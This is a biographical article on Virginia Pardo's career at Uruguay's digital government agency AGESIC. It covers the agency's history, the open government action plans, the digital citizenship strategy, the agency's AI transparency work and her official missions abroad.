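# Virginia Pardo: a career in digital government at Uruguay's AGESIC

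## AGESIC, and Pardo's training and entry

Virginia Pardo is a Uruguayan public official who directs the Information Society Area of AGESIC, the digital government agency within Uruguay's Presidency of the Republic. AGESIC (Agencia de Gobierno Electrónico y Sociedad de la Información y del Conocimiento) works on areas including online public services, cybersecurity and electronic health records. Pardo's area handles digital policy, open government and the population's digital skills. *Virginia Pardo*, an undated profile page from the Open Government Partnership, also lists Pardo as Uruguay's point of contact with the partnership, an international alliance whose member governments agree on transparency and participation commitments with civil society.

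The most recent dated record of Pardo's directorship is from June 2026. The Presidencia de la República, the president's office, used the title when it sent Pardo abroad from 24 to 27 June to represent Uruguay at a regional summit on the ethics of artificial intelligence.

### Where the agency came from

Aguirre (2025), in *Evolución y desarrollo institucional de AGESIC*, reconstructed the agency's history for the United Nations Development Programme from laws, annual reports, internal documents and 13 interviews. Pardo was one of the interviewees. Aguirre agreed on the interview list and questions with the study's institutional counterpart, so the study is more reliable on dates and legal changes than on how well the agency has performed.

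Digital policy was close to the president before AGESIC existed. In 1994 the government placed its national computing commission under the Office of Planning and Budget, and two years later it set up a committee there to modernise the state. In 2000 it added a National Committee for the Information Society, which the president chaired, with an operating arm called Uruguay en Red. That effort faded during an economic downturn and repeated changes in leadership. According to Aguirre, by 2004 the country had neither a clear digital strategy nor an institution that could carry one out.

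Tabaré Vázquez became president in March 2005 and announced an honorary advisory group on information technology. The group recommended a lasting institution, and parliament created one in article 72 of Law 17.930, of 19 December 2005. The law gave the new agency technical autonomy and the task of improving services to citizens through information technology. It also transferred to the agency the duties of the 2000 committee, which had included digital literacy and the modernisation of public administration. The information society part of AGESIC's mandate, from which Pardo's present area takes its name, therefore predates the agency.

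The agency's original name referred only to electronic government. A 2007 law added the information and knowledge society. Presidential resolutions, including a 2024 one on one of Pardo's missions abroad, use a longer name that refers to the "development" of electronic government.

AGESIC had about 30 staff in 2008. Between 2010 and 2014 the number passed 200, and the agency took on open government, a digital health programme and a network of citizen service centres that had belonged to the Office of Planning and Budget. Aguirre stresses that this concentration of responsibilities is unusual. Other countries in the region tend to spread them over several institutions, while in Uruguay one agency both writes digital policy and runs many of the systems that carry it out. Because AGESIC covers most of the field, its staff can move between very different jobs in digital government without changing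 employers.

### The Honorary Board, the executive director and the areas

The Honorary Board (Consejo Directivo Honorario) heads AGESIC, setting the general lines of work and evaluating the results. The 2005 law provided for six members, but the board now has five: the executive director, a representative of the Presidency and three others whom the executive branch appoints. While Luis Lacalle Pou was president, the Presidency gave its seat to a very senior official, its prosecretary Mariana Cabrera.

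The executive director runs the agency from day to day. According to the Presidencia de la República (2025), which filled the post in March 2025, the director sits on the Honorary Board, represents the agency and manages its operating structure. The legal basis for the role is still article 72, in the wording parliament gave it in 2011. The president appoints the director by resolution, so the succession of directors is much easier to date than the careers of the people under them.

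Each area has a director, who ranks below the executive director, and each division within an area has a manager. Aguirre's list of interviewees includes Pardo as director of the Information Society Area and Ninoschka Dante, a colleague whose name often appears beside Pardo's in papers on open government, as manager of open government. At least one area, information technology, also has a deputy director. AGESIC (2013) describes the Honorary Board as sitting under the Presidency and supervising the areas through the executive directorate. An area director is therefore two levels below the board, though senior staff do appear before it in person.

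Three smaller regulators, for personal data protection, access to public information and electronic certification, are partly outside this hierarchy. Each depends on AGESIC for its budget but has technical autonomy and its own executive council, on which AGESIC's executive director sits with two specialists. Pardo's area coordinates the work of the data protection and public information bodies.

The board approves the organisational structure and has changed it often. The first version, from 2007, had four areas, and none of them had "citizenship" or "information society" in its name. Both labels came later, and they have since traded places in the hierarchy. The board's 2013 structure and the revised one that AGESIC (2015) published two years later put them at different levels from the chart in Aguirre's study:

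| Structure | Information society | Digital citizenship |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 (AGESIC) | A division inside the executive directorate | An area |
| 2015 (AGESIC) | A unit under the executive and deputy executive directorates | An area, with divisions for citizen relations, service channels and citizens' rights |
| 2025 (Aguirre) | One of eight areas | A division |

Pardo has directed areas named "digital citizenship" and "information society". Digital citizenship was at the top level of the agency in 2015 and is one level lower today, while information society has moved up. Pardo's change of title from one directorship to the other was not by itself a promotion, because both posts rank as area director.

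Job titles also leave out an employee's grade. In May 2019 the board authorised an accountant with a grade 15 professional post to take on other functions temporarily, and its resolution listed the post separately from those functions. Pardo's title of area director describes Pardo's responsibilities but doesn't show which civil service post, if any, Pardo also holds.

### Four executive directors

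Pardo has worked at AGESIC under every executive director it has had. The first, José Clastornik, took office in 2007, according to Aguirre, after the government had formed the Honorary Board. Clastornik was still in the post in November 2019, when AGESIC (2019) listed the executive director among the speakers at a meeting of digital government leaders. Clastornik left in March 2020, when the government changed after three terms under the same political force. Aguirre puts Clastornik's tenure at fifteen years, but these dates give about thirteen.

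On 18 June 2020, about three months after Clastornik left, the Presidency appointed Hebert Paguas to run AGESIC, according to a board resolution from that August (AGESIC, 2020). While running AGESIC, Paguas was also director general of the Presidency, a senior administrative post in the office above the agency.

Daniel Mordecki was appointed on 6 March 2025, in the first week of the next government. The Presidencia de la República (2025) accepted Mordecki's resignation on 23 December, effective 17 December, and gave no reason for it.

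The Presidencia de la República appointed Cristina Zubillaga, AGESIC's present executive director, in a resolution of April 2026. *Curriculum Vitae* (Zubillaga, 2019) mentions a seat on AGESIC's first Honorary Board and a period as deputy executive director, both before Zubillaga moved to Montevideo's city government and set up a department for sustainable and smart development there in 2016. By 2019 Zubillaga had returned to AGESIC as an adviser, and the programme of that November's meeting gives Zubillaga's title as Digital Agenda coordinator. Pardo and Zubillaga were therefore both working with AGESIC in 2019, several years before Zubillaga headed the agency with Pardo as one of its area directors.

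Dated documents show Pardo at the agency before and after each change of leadership. Pardo reported to the Honorary Board in May 2019, under Clastornik. In October 2024, in the last months of the Lacalle Pou government, the Presidencia de la República (2024) identified Pardo as director of the Information Society Area in a resolution on a United Nations regional meeting in Lima. It used the same title in September 2025, under Mordecki, and in June 2026, two months after Zubillaga's appointment.

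Not every area kept its director through this period, as Aguirre's interviewees include former directors of digital health, digital services and information security. Aguirre attributes much of AGESIC's stability to a technical profile that successive governments have respected. Pardo's tenure is consistent with that but is weak evidence for it, because one director's long stay can have many causes. The three other directors may also have left for reasons unrelated to politics.

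### Education and date of entry

Official papers from around 2020 give Pardo the title "Ing.", the Spanish abbreviation for engineer. AGESIC (2019) used it in the Honorary Board's minutes of 2 May 2019, when Pardo and Dante joined the meeting to present a proposal on citizen funds for open government. Pardo's (2020) AGESIC slides on open data end with the same title. The Presidency's resolutions from 2024 to 2026 use "Sra." (Ms) instead.

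Pardo's education, earlier jobs and date of joining AGESIC are unknown. The OGP profile gives only the present post, and *Faces of Open Government*, an OGP interview with Pardo, covers service design, artificial intelligence and digital skills but none of these details. The July 2026 resolution from the Presidencia de la República gives the executive director, Zubillaga, the title "Ing.", and the International Institute of Communications' speaker biography, *Cristina Zubillaga*, lists a computer engineering degree from the University of the Republic and a master's degree in information systems from ORT University Uruguay. No similar biography is available to show which degree lies behind Pardo's title.

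Pardo's date of entry would be useful to know because AGESIC changed so much in its first decade. In 2008 it had a founding team of 30 that was still drafting the basic laws on data protection and access to information. By 2014 it was an established agency of more than 200 people, and its duties already included open government.

*Open government in Uruguay* (2015), a study from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, acknowledges the help of AGESIC's staff with interviews and fieldwork, and thanks Pardo and Dante in particular. This suggests that by 2015 Pardo was already at the agency, or at least working closely with it, but it doesn't show for how long.

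Pardo's 2016 blog post *Open Government* is too ambiguous to establish an earlier date of entry. Written for OGP's regional meeting in Montevideo, it looks back over five years and recalls that "when we first started the process in Uruguay", nobody really knew what open government was. Uruguay joined OGP in 2011, so Pardo may be remembering being there at the start. But the post welcomes visitors on the country's behalf, and its "we" fits Uruguay or its government at least as well as a group that included Pardo.

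## Open government work and the Digital Citizenship Area

By about 2013, Pardo was directing AGESIC's Digital Citizenship Area and coordinating Uruguay's open government programme. An author note lists both roles in *La Promesa del Gobierno Abierto*, an essay collection edited by Hofmann, Ramírez-Alujas and Bojórquez Pereznieto (2016), for which Pardo wrote a chapter with José Clastornik, then head of AGESIC. The 2016 date is that of a copy posted online, and the chapter is older, probably from 2012 or 2013. It treats a plan from April 2012 as new and refers to José Mujica, whose term ended in 2015, as president. Another contributor reports web searches from July 2012.

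The note also gives Pardo's education and earlier work, which the later official papers leave out. Pardo graduated in computer engineering from the University of the Republic and managed software development projects at ANTEL, the state telecommunications company. Pardo also taught project management and IT service management. The note doesn't date any of this, so the year Pardo joined AGESIC is unknown, but it can't be much later than 2013.

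Besides working on open government, Pardo was responsible, according to the note, for the projects that dealt most directly with the state's relations with citizens. This is consistent with the Digital Citizenship Area's divisions in 2015.

### The first action plan

A national action plan is a set of commitments that an OGP member publishes and that independent researchers later assess. In November 2011, the government set up a working group, led by AGESIC, to write Uruguay's first plan. The group had members from six state bodies but only one civil society organisation, the access to information group CAinfo, which the government chose.

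Clastornik and Pardo wrote in their chapter that the group consulted the public online in March 2012 and used citizens' contributions to complete the final version. But according to independent reviewers, whose findings U4 summarises, the consultation lasted one week and drew 32 proposals, most of which had little to do with the plan. Nobody told contributors whether the group had used their proposals, and the group rejected CAinfo's proposals for wider participation. The plan's 18 commitments largely repeated what the government was already doing, which may help to explain why the reviewers found 15 of them complete or substantially complete.

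### How the second plan was made

In a 2013 resolution, the Honorary Board called on all public bodies, academia and civil society to submit projects for the next plan, which was meant to cover 2013 and 2014 (AGESIC, 2020). The process took longer than expected, and the plan ran from 2014 to 2016.

AGESIC first enlarged the working group, adding an academic, a representative of the departmental governments and a second civil society member. The government agreed to let civil society choose its own representatives, and UNESCO joined as an outside observer. The group also had to pass citizens' comments to the public bodies concerned, which had to answer every one, according to *Gobierno abierto*, a paper describing the new process as a model for other countries.

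AGESIC then sent public bodies guidelines for proposing projects and commented on their drafts. It put the shortlisted projects online for two months, but the public sent only 34 comments, four of which recommended specific changes. Most of the outside influence on the plan came through in-person meetings, which AGESIC called *mesas de diálogo*, or round tables.

The first round table, on access to public information, met on 22 and 29 May 2014. *Relatorías Mesas de Diálogo de Gobierno Abierto*, the official record by Pérez García and Barzilai, lists Pardo, Juan Berton and Ninoschka Dante as AGESIC's members of the open government working group. Pardo opened the first session by presenting the round table as a place where the state, civil society and academia could build something together. Berton followed with slides on OGP and Uruguay's plan.

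Lilián Abracinskas, director of the women's health organisation MYSU, pointed out that governments had sought ideas from civil society before. She asked whether these proposals would become state plans, given the coming change of government. Pardo replied that the plan would last two years but the aim was to build a long-term policy. Dante said that proposals had to be viable and that commitments should hold beyond 2015. Neither could offer a guarantee, and the moderator had already told participants that the government would make the final decision.

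A second round table, on electronic government, met on 26 June and 3 July. Pérez García's *Relatoría Segunda Mesa de Diálogo de Gobierno Abierto* reports that Pardo again explained OGP and Uruguay's part in it. Participants introduced, sorted and ranked their proposals, then returned a week later to record what they could agree on. These agreements were material for the plan, but according to the record, the round table was not a decision-making body.

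The government and civil society looked for proposals that had a public body to lead the work, a realistic chance of being carried out and a worthwhile effect, and made these into commitments. U4's interviewees said they reached consensus without ever having to vote. They classed a proposal as an "agreement" if everyone saw its value but it lacked something, such as a measurable goal. The remaining proposals went on a list for later. Civil society made 63 proposals at the two round tables. Of these, 25 went into the plan, five became agreements, 32 went on the list and one was still under evaluation. One successful proposal, from CAinfo, was for a single place to find all the state's statistics.

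The last step was a monitoring system, which the first plan had lacked. Every six months, each responsible body was to report its progress on a standard form, and AGESIC would combine the forms into the government's self-assessment for OGP.

Pardo's documented role was to present the process and answer for it to its critics. The records don't show who designed the method or drafted particular commitments, so credit for those goes to AGESIC and its partners as a whole.

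### The U4 study

U4 published its study in October 2015, while the second plan was under way. Aránzazu Guillán Montero interviewed 12 people for it in Montevideo in late April 2015 and followed a handful of access to information commitments through both plans. The interviewees included Pardo and Dante, whom Guillán Montero thanks for their help. Two more worked for the access to information regulator, a unit within AGESIC, so a third of the interviewees came from the institution under study.

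Guillán Montero gives AGESIC much of the credit for keeping the plans going. The agency coordinated the other bodies, gave them technical help and carried out commitments of its own. Its open government team had only five people, though they could call on other specialists. In the study, Guillán Montero describes the team as highly committed and says it learned from the first plan's mistakes, but doesn't single out individual members for praise.

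The main criticism was that the plans left the limits of the 2008 access to information law in place. The law's regulator wasn't independent and had only six staff and three unpaid directors, and the law offered weak appeals when an official refused a request. Uruguay scored 91 out of 150 in an international rating of such laws, but only 11 out of 30 for appeals. The action plans funded no changes to the regulator or the appeals process. They paid for training, publicity and new online systems, which could help the law work better but couldn't change what it said. In a survey that the study cites, only 26% of adults knew the law existed.

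This criticism is convincing even though AGESIC helped with the research, because it goes against the agency's interests. But it is mostly a criticism of the government and parliament, since a team inside AGESIC could propose changes to the law but not make them.

Guillán Montero also warned that the round tables might not last. AGESIC had no dedicated budget for consultation, and civil society groups took part unpaid. The working group had not met for some time when the interviews took place.

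### The third plan and the Montevideo meeting

The third round table met in September 2015 to discuss transparency and accountability. Open Government Partnership's *Relatoría Tercera Mesa de Diálogo* (2015) identifies Pardo as director of Digital Citizenship and lists Silvia González alongside Pardo and Dante, in place of Berton. Pardo again introduced the process and said the discussions would feed into a third plan, with work to start in January 2016. The subjects had become more political. The president of the Electoral Court said the court lacked the staff and money to audit political parties' accounts, and agreed to meet civil society groups about it.

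By the fourth round table, in April 2016, Dante was moderating and Pardo was one of eight AGESIC staff present. Open Government Partnership's *Relatoría Cuarta Mesa de Dialogo y Trabajo Colaborativo* (2016) records Dante explaining how an idea becomes a commitment. A commitment had to be specific and measurable, with a timetable that fitted between June 2016 and June 2018. The schedule was a first draft in May, a public consultation in June and final approval in July.

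In between, Montevideo hosted OGP's regional meeting for the Americas from 31 May to 2 June. About 500 people from 17 countries attended, according to IT for Change's *2016 OGP Regional Americas Meeting in Montevideo*, and AGESIC was one of the organisers. The blog post *Open Government* was written for this meeting, so it dates from late May or early June 2016.

The post doesn't name an author, and Pardo's Open Government Partnership profile lists only a later interview under "authored content". The post describes civil society's experience as well as the government's, so Pardo may have had co-authors. It is safer to read it as the view of the people running Uruguay's process than as Pardo's alone.

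The post discusses the first plan more frankly than the chapter with Clastornik did. According to the post, the plan "was not as successful as we would have liked", and neither the government nor civil society had worked in this way before. The second plan went better because the round tables gave the two sides somewhere to talk. The post lists atuservicio.uy, a website that helps people choose a healthcare provider, among the results. Daniel Carranza of the civil society group DATA had told the 2015 round table that the site grew out of an earlier round table.

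The post then argues that open government has limits, because Uruguay's process works by consensus and some long-standing problems need open disagreement, which has to happen elsewhere. It also calls for "fewer grandiose statements and more action". This is a reasonable defence of modest plans, but the reliance on consensus also helps to explain the gap that U4 found. It is hard to reform a law on which officials disagree through a process that adopts only what everyone accepts. The post counts better legislation among the achievements. This legislation gave public bodies a new duty to publish information in open formats, which was a real change, but it didn't create an independent regulator or improve appeals.

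Rivoir and Landinelli (2017), in *Open Government Plan 2011-2015, Uruguay*, counted 75 commitments in the third plan, up from 40 in the second and 18 in the first. They interviewed 18 officials, activists and academics between November 2016 and January 2017. The activists said that the state's consultative bodies in general had little effect on policy, and that officials sometimes used them to approve decisions already made. The activists had a higher opinion of the action plans and thought the plans' most innovative feature was that participation actually worked.

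### The fourth plan and the end of the directorship

Pardo still directed the Digital Citizenship Area when preparations for the fourth plan began. AGESIC's undated notice *Avances en el proceso de implementación y seguimiento del 3er Plan* lists Pardo as the area's director and Uruguay's focal point for OGP. Pardo announced that AGESIC would publish its first self-assessment of the third plan in August and hold a round table on transparency and corruption in November to start collecting proposals for the fourth. The notice is most likely from 2017, since the third plan began in mid-2016.

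By then AGESIC had a website, the Mirador de Gobierno Abierto, where anyone could check progress on each of the 75 commitments. Analía Bettoni, whose institute assessed the plans for OGP, said at the same meeting that commitments had become more specific and more relevant since the first plan. The institute had criticised that plan, which makes Bettoni's opinion more credible, but AGESIC wrote the summary of the remarks.

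The government approved the fourth plan by a decree published in January 2019. One of its commitments was to prepare an agreed proposal by the end of that year for reforming the access to information law. An action plan finally covered the subject of U4's main criticism, but the commitment was only to draft a reform, not to pass one.

Pardo directed the Digital Citizenship Area from about 2013 until at least about 2017, and possibly for much longer. She later moved to the Information Society Area, by June 2022 at the latest.

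### Citizen funds and open data

In May 2019, Pardo and Dante proposed citizen funds to the Honorary Board. If the funds were for civil society groups, they would have partly addressed the lack of money that U4 had found. The board's minutes record the proposal but don't show that AGESIC ever paid out any money.

Pardo's more technical work includes a talk on open data, probably given in 2019 or 2020, since the slides cite a 2019 OGP report and went online in May 2020. Pardo advised public bodies to plan for publication from the start, for example by writing open data requirements into tenders and supplier contracts. Pardo also advised them to remove identifying details from personal information, publish in formats that other systems can read, and list the data in a national catalogue so that people can find it. The slides end with OGP's argument that published information can improve government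 only if it is useful and people use it.

### Point of contact with OGP

Pardo has represented Uruguay in the Open Government Partnership (OGP) since at least about 2017. She kept the role when she changed areas, and has held two different directorships in that time.

The Open Government Partnership (2025) reports that AGESIC still leads the open government process, together with a working group from government and civil society. According to its page on Uruguay, the fifth plan was the first to include parliament and the courts as well as the executive. Civil society took less part in carrying out that plan than in writing it, a criticism U4 also made of the second plan.

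## Director of the Information Society Area

Pardo has directed the Information Society Area since at least June 2022, and quite possibly since AGESIC created it. The earliest known document to give Pardo this title is a resolution of 21 June 2022, in which the Presidencia de la República (2022) authorised a trip to Finland and Estonia.

### How the area came about

In May 2018 AGESIC apparently had no Information Society Area. In slides from that month, Diana Parra Silva, then the agency's digital agenda manager, listed one area for the digital agenda (the government's national plan for digital policy) and six for digital government (Parra Silva, 2018). One of the six was "Ciudadanía" (citizenship), evidently short for the area that Pardo had been directing.

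The new area was in place three years later. In September 2021, President Lacalle Pou doubled a web development contract based on a report that "la Directora del Área Sociedad de la Información" had written on 21 May. The Presidencia de la República didn't name the director in its resolution, but the feminine title shows that she was a woman. She was probably Pardo, who held the post 13 months after the report, though Pardo could have had a predecessor.

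AGESIC therefore created the area between May 2018 and May 2021. Zubillaga still had the title of Digital Agenda coordinator in November 2019, which may mean that the change came later, but this is weak evidence because a coordinator could also have worked inside the new area.

Much of the old Digital Citizenship Area's work continues under Pardo, although none of the eight areas that Aguirre lists in 2025 has "citizenship" in its name. The Information Society Area is now responsible for open government and for coordinating the regulators for personal data and public information. AGESIC began that coordination in its early years, when it set up a citizens' rights directorate so that the two regulators could agree on common criteria and issue joint decisions. By 2015 citizens' rights was a division of the Digital Citizenship Area.

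The Information Society Area also coordinates digital policy, which had its own area in 2018. AGESIC probably merged the digital agenda and citizenship areas, and Pardo, who had been running one of them, took charge of the combined area. This is an inference from the lists of duties, and there is no record of the Honorary Board deciding on a merger. If it is right, Pardo's new role was mostly an expansion of her previous one.

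### What the area does

Aguirre describes the area's aim as an inclusive digital society centred on people. Besides its work on digital policy, open government and the two regulators, the area has three main tasks: teaching digital skills, improving how citizens deal with the state, and researching the progress of digital government. It coordinates the regulators but doesn't run them.

The 2021 contract extension followed the director's request for more programming time to correct errors on 50 central government websites and to develop gub.uy, the state's main portal, including its pages for online procedures. It covered up to 19,000 hours, at a cost of up to 38.9 million pesos. AGESIC has a separate Digital Services Area, whose job, according to Aguirre, is to standardise and improve citizens' online dealings with the state. The boundary between the two areas is not obvious and may have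 changed since 2021.

In an interview with the Open Government Partnership, Pardo explained how AGESIC finds out what users need before it builds a service. Staff run online surveys, workshops, focus groups and tests. The results can show, for example, whether people want a mobile app or would rather get messages by email.

The area also appears to be responsible for digital accessibility for people with disabilities. In slides prepared for the International Telecommunication Union about Uruguay's digital agenda, AGESIC listed accessibility under the heading "Sociedad de la Información", together with the digital citizenship strategy. The slides cite a 2020 law and a 2022 decree on accessibility, and mention accessible design and a remediation plan.

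### The digital citizenship strategy

The area's main domestic product is the digital citizenship strategy, a national plan for the skills and practices that people need in digital settings. In August 2019, AGESIC and UNESCO's Montevideo office convened a working group, the Grupo de Trabajo de Ciudadanía Digital, to recommend a common approach. The first version of the strategy, the group's *Estrategia de Ciudadanía Digital*, lists 14 member organisations, including AGESIC, UNESCO, two ministries, the national human rights institution, three universities, UNICEF and Plan Ceibal, which gives computers to schoolchildren.

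The group discussed its ideas at a 2019 conference, in five sessions on early childhood, young people, older people, gender and the media. It held a public consultation between June and September 2020 and published the strategy that September. One of the strategy's main objectives was to make the group permanent. The Honorary Board formally recognised the group in 2021.

The group, Grupo de Trabajo de Ciudadanía Digital, later explained its terms in a concept paper, *Construyendo ciudadanía en entornos digitales*. By then the group included the central bank and the ministries of labour and social development. The paper lists as contributors Valeria Colombo and Magdalena Seijo of AGESIC, Virginia Alonso of the industry ministry, and María Bedrossian of Inefop, the national employment and training institute. The group also acknowledged Roxana Morduchowicz, a UNESCO consultant on education and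 technology, for an essential contribution to the 2020 strategy.

#### The 2023 revision

The group began to revise the strategy in mid-2023. Its guide for participants, *Revisión de la Estrategia de Ciudadanía Digital* (Grupo de Trabajo de Ciudadanía Digital, 2023), explained that the pandemic and recent advances in artificial intelligence had made many of the terms and practices in the first version outdated.

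The revision started in June with *mesas de diálogo*, the same name that AGESIC had used for its open government round tables. People from government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations met online in two sessions of two and a half hours, one on the concepts and the other on the objectives. Each participant had about two minutes per round. The group recorded ideas without naming who proposed them, and agreed to judge every proposal by its relevance, feasibility and fit with existing priorities.

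The group wrote a draft in July and August, and the heads of the member organisations reviewed it in September. A public consultation opened on 25 September and ran through October. In November the group assessed the comments and answered all of them on AGESIC's participation website. It had planned to publish the new strategy in January 2024 but did so in March.

The process was much like the open government round tables that Pardo used to introduce, including the promise of a reply to everyone who commented. However, the 2023 participants didn't have to reach a consensus, and the working group alone chose what to adopt. This made it easier to include contested ideas but gave participants less control over the result. It's unclear whether Pardo designed the process, since AGESIC had worked with outside groups since its first years and the published documents don't attribute the method to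 anyone.

#### The three dimensions

The new version, Grupo de Trabajo de Ciudadanía Digital's *Estrategia Nacional de Ciudadanía Digital* (2024), covers 2024 to 2028. It keeps the earlier division of skills into three dimensions but changes what they describe:

| 2020 version | 2024–2028 version | Some of the skills in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical and reflective use | Understanding how the digital environment works and its conditions | Judging sources; understanding data, algorithms and AI |
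| Responsible and safe use | Coexistence and practices in the digital environment | Managing privacy, risks and time online; knowing where to report abuse |
| Creative and participatory use | Creation and participation in the digital environment | Making content; using open data, public services and ways to take part in politics |

The 2020 dimensions referred to how individuals used technology. The 2024 wording gives more weight to the environment around them, which a few large companies largely control. The group argues that data, algorithms and platforms are not neutral and can cause collective harm, just as environmental damage can affect a whole society even where nobody can prove an individual injury. People therefore need to understand how the system works as well as how to behave in it. The 2020 version already covered understanding algorithms, but the new one adds a separate skill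 on AI and its effects on areas such as work, health and education.

The strategy concentrates on what the group calls fundamental digital skills, such as critical thinking and problem solving. It gives less attention to instrumental skills, the ability to operate devices and applications, though the group accepts that people need both. A 2022 national survey offers some support for this choice. It found that 90% of people aged 14 and over used the internet and 83% used it every day, with most of the recent growth among people over 65 and those with little schooling. But it also found that skills still varied a lot with age and education. Someone who struggles to use a phone probably needs help with that more than a course on how algorithms rank content.

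The strategy's objectives fall under governance, awareness and skills, and research. They are broad, and include strengthening the subject's place in school curricula and training people to train others. The group sets specific targets in an annual plan and reports on them at year's end. Much of the strategy therefore depends on what the member organisations choose to do.

The strategy credits the working group as a whole, so Pardo can't be counted as its author. Pardo is known to have directed the area responsible for the subject and to have explained the strategy in public. In the OGP interview, Pardo described it as a guide that public and private organisations could use to design their own training, and said that Uruguay had approved the second version "earlier this year", which dates the interview to 2024.

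### Duties in artificial intelligence

By the time of the interview, Pardo's job had come to include artificial intelligence. Pardo presented two AGESIC projects to OGP's readers. One, the State AI Observatory, publishes and updates basic information about the AI applications that government bodies use. The other, a guide with recommendations on algorithmic transparency, is meant to help organisations find and correct bias or unfair results.

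The observatory was a commitment in Uruguay's OGP action plan for 2021 to 2024. It was therefore as much an open government project as a technological one, which helps explain why Pardo presented it. Pardo also linked AI to the 2008 access to information law, saying that when a public body uses AI to provide a service or support a decision, the state must guarantee access to the relevant public information. This guarantee depends on the strength of the law, and U4 had found in 2015 that the law's appeals process was weak.

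Pardo used "we" when describing the work on both projects, and it is unclear which staff carried them out. Aguirre lists the national AI strategy among AGESIC's responsibilities but doesn't assign AI to any one area. Pardo may share the work on AI with colleagues in technology or information security.

The guide's recommendations are not binding. AGESIC was still preparing binding rules in November 2026, according to la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026). It was working on a proposal for safeguards on the state's use of AI and planned to send it to the executive branch.

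### Official missions

An official mission is travel abroad on state business, which the Presidency authorises by a resolution that names the official and the purpose. Four such resolutions between 2022 and 2026 concern Pardo as director of the Information Society Area:

| Authorised dates | Place | Event | Who was to pay for the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June to 4 July 2022 | Helsinki and Tallinn | Meetings with digital government authorities | UN Population Fund |
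| 10 to 12 October 2024 | Lima | Session of the UN's regional economic commission | The organisers |
| 10 to 13 September 2025 | Santiago | Network of women leaders in digital policy; school of digital transformation | The organisers |
| 24 to 27 June 2026 | Santo Domingo | Ministerial summit on the ethics of AI | The organisers |

The resolutions are good evidence of Pardo's duties but don't prove Pardo made the trips. A late cancellation is unlikely in at least one case, because the Presidency signed the Santiago resolution on the day Pardo was due to leave.

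#### Helsinki and Tallinn, 2022

Pardo was to travel to Finland and Estonia with Hebert Paguas, then AGESIC's executive director. A November 2021 law had provided for a commission, coordinated by AGESIC, to draw up a national population register. The UN Population Fund invited the agency to see how Finland had built its own register. The stop in Tallinn was a more general exchange with the Estonian authorities. Uruguay and Estonia both belonged to Digital Nations, a group of governments with advanced digital services.

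The only reason the Presidency gave for choosing Paguas and Pardo was the importance of the subject. A population register brings together personal data on everyone in the country, so Pardo's work with the data protection regulator may have been a reason for choosing her. There is no evidence that she went on to direct the register project.

#### Lima, 2024

The meeting in Lima, from 9 to 11 October, was the 40th session of the UN Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish). Uruguay had a formal role as chair of the region's ministerial conference on the information society, a forum linked to ECLAC. The eighth conference took place in Uruguay in 2022, according to ECLAC slides. The slides also describe the regional digital agenda, eLAC, whose five lines of action range from the basic conditions for a digital society to governance and regional cooperation.

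As chair, Uruguay was expected to report on what the conference had done since ECLAC's previous session. The organisers invited Pardo by name, but the Presidencia de la República (2024) didn't say who would give the report. Pardo was due to leave Montevideo on 10 October, the second day of the session. If the report was scheduled for the opening day, someone else must have presented it.

#### Santiago, 2025

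Pardo attended two events in Santiago. One was the annual meeting of a network of women leaders in digital policy from the European Union, Latin America and the Caribbean. The network, part of a partnership between the two regions called the EU-LAC Digital Alliance, was meeting in person for the first time. Members were to compare their work, agree on next steps and help more women take leading roles in digital policy.

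The other event was a school of digital transformation and innovation, which ECLAC ran with the development bank CAF and Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre. The Presidencia de la República (2025) highlighted its session on gender and measuring digital gaps between women and men, a subject close to the research side of Pardo's area. The organisers again invited Pardo by name. The authorisation was to "participate actively" in both events and didn't mention a lecture or any office in the network.

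#### Santo Domingo, 2026

Pardo had the most explicit mandate for the summit in Santo Domingo on 25 and 26 June 2026. The Dominican government's technology office organised it with CAF and UNESCO. It was the third such meeting, after declarations in Santiago in 2023 and Montevideo in 2024. It was due to adopt another declaration and approve a regional roadmap on ethical AI for 2026 and 2027.

Uruguay chaired the regional working group on AI and was to hand over the chair to the Dominican Republic at the summit. The Presidencia de la República (2026) sent Pardo to represent Uruguay in the high-level discussions with ministers, the approval of the roadmap and the handover. This time the organisers had asked for a representative of AGESIC without naming one, and the Presidency chose Pardo for "technical suitability". Pardo was to speak alone for the country, after being assigned to accompany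 the head of the agency in 2022.

Uruguay held the chair, and it isn't clear whether Pardo personally led the group's meetings before the summit. The handover concerned only that regional role, and there is no sign that Pardo has since left the Information Society Area.
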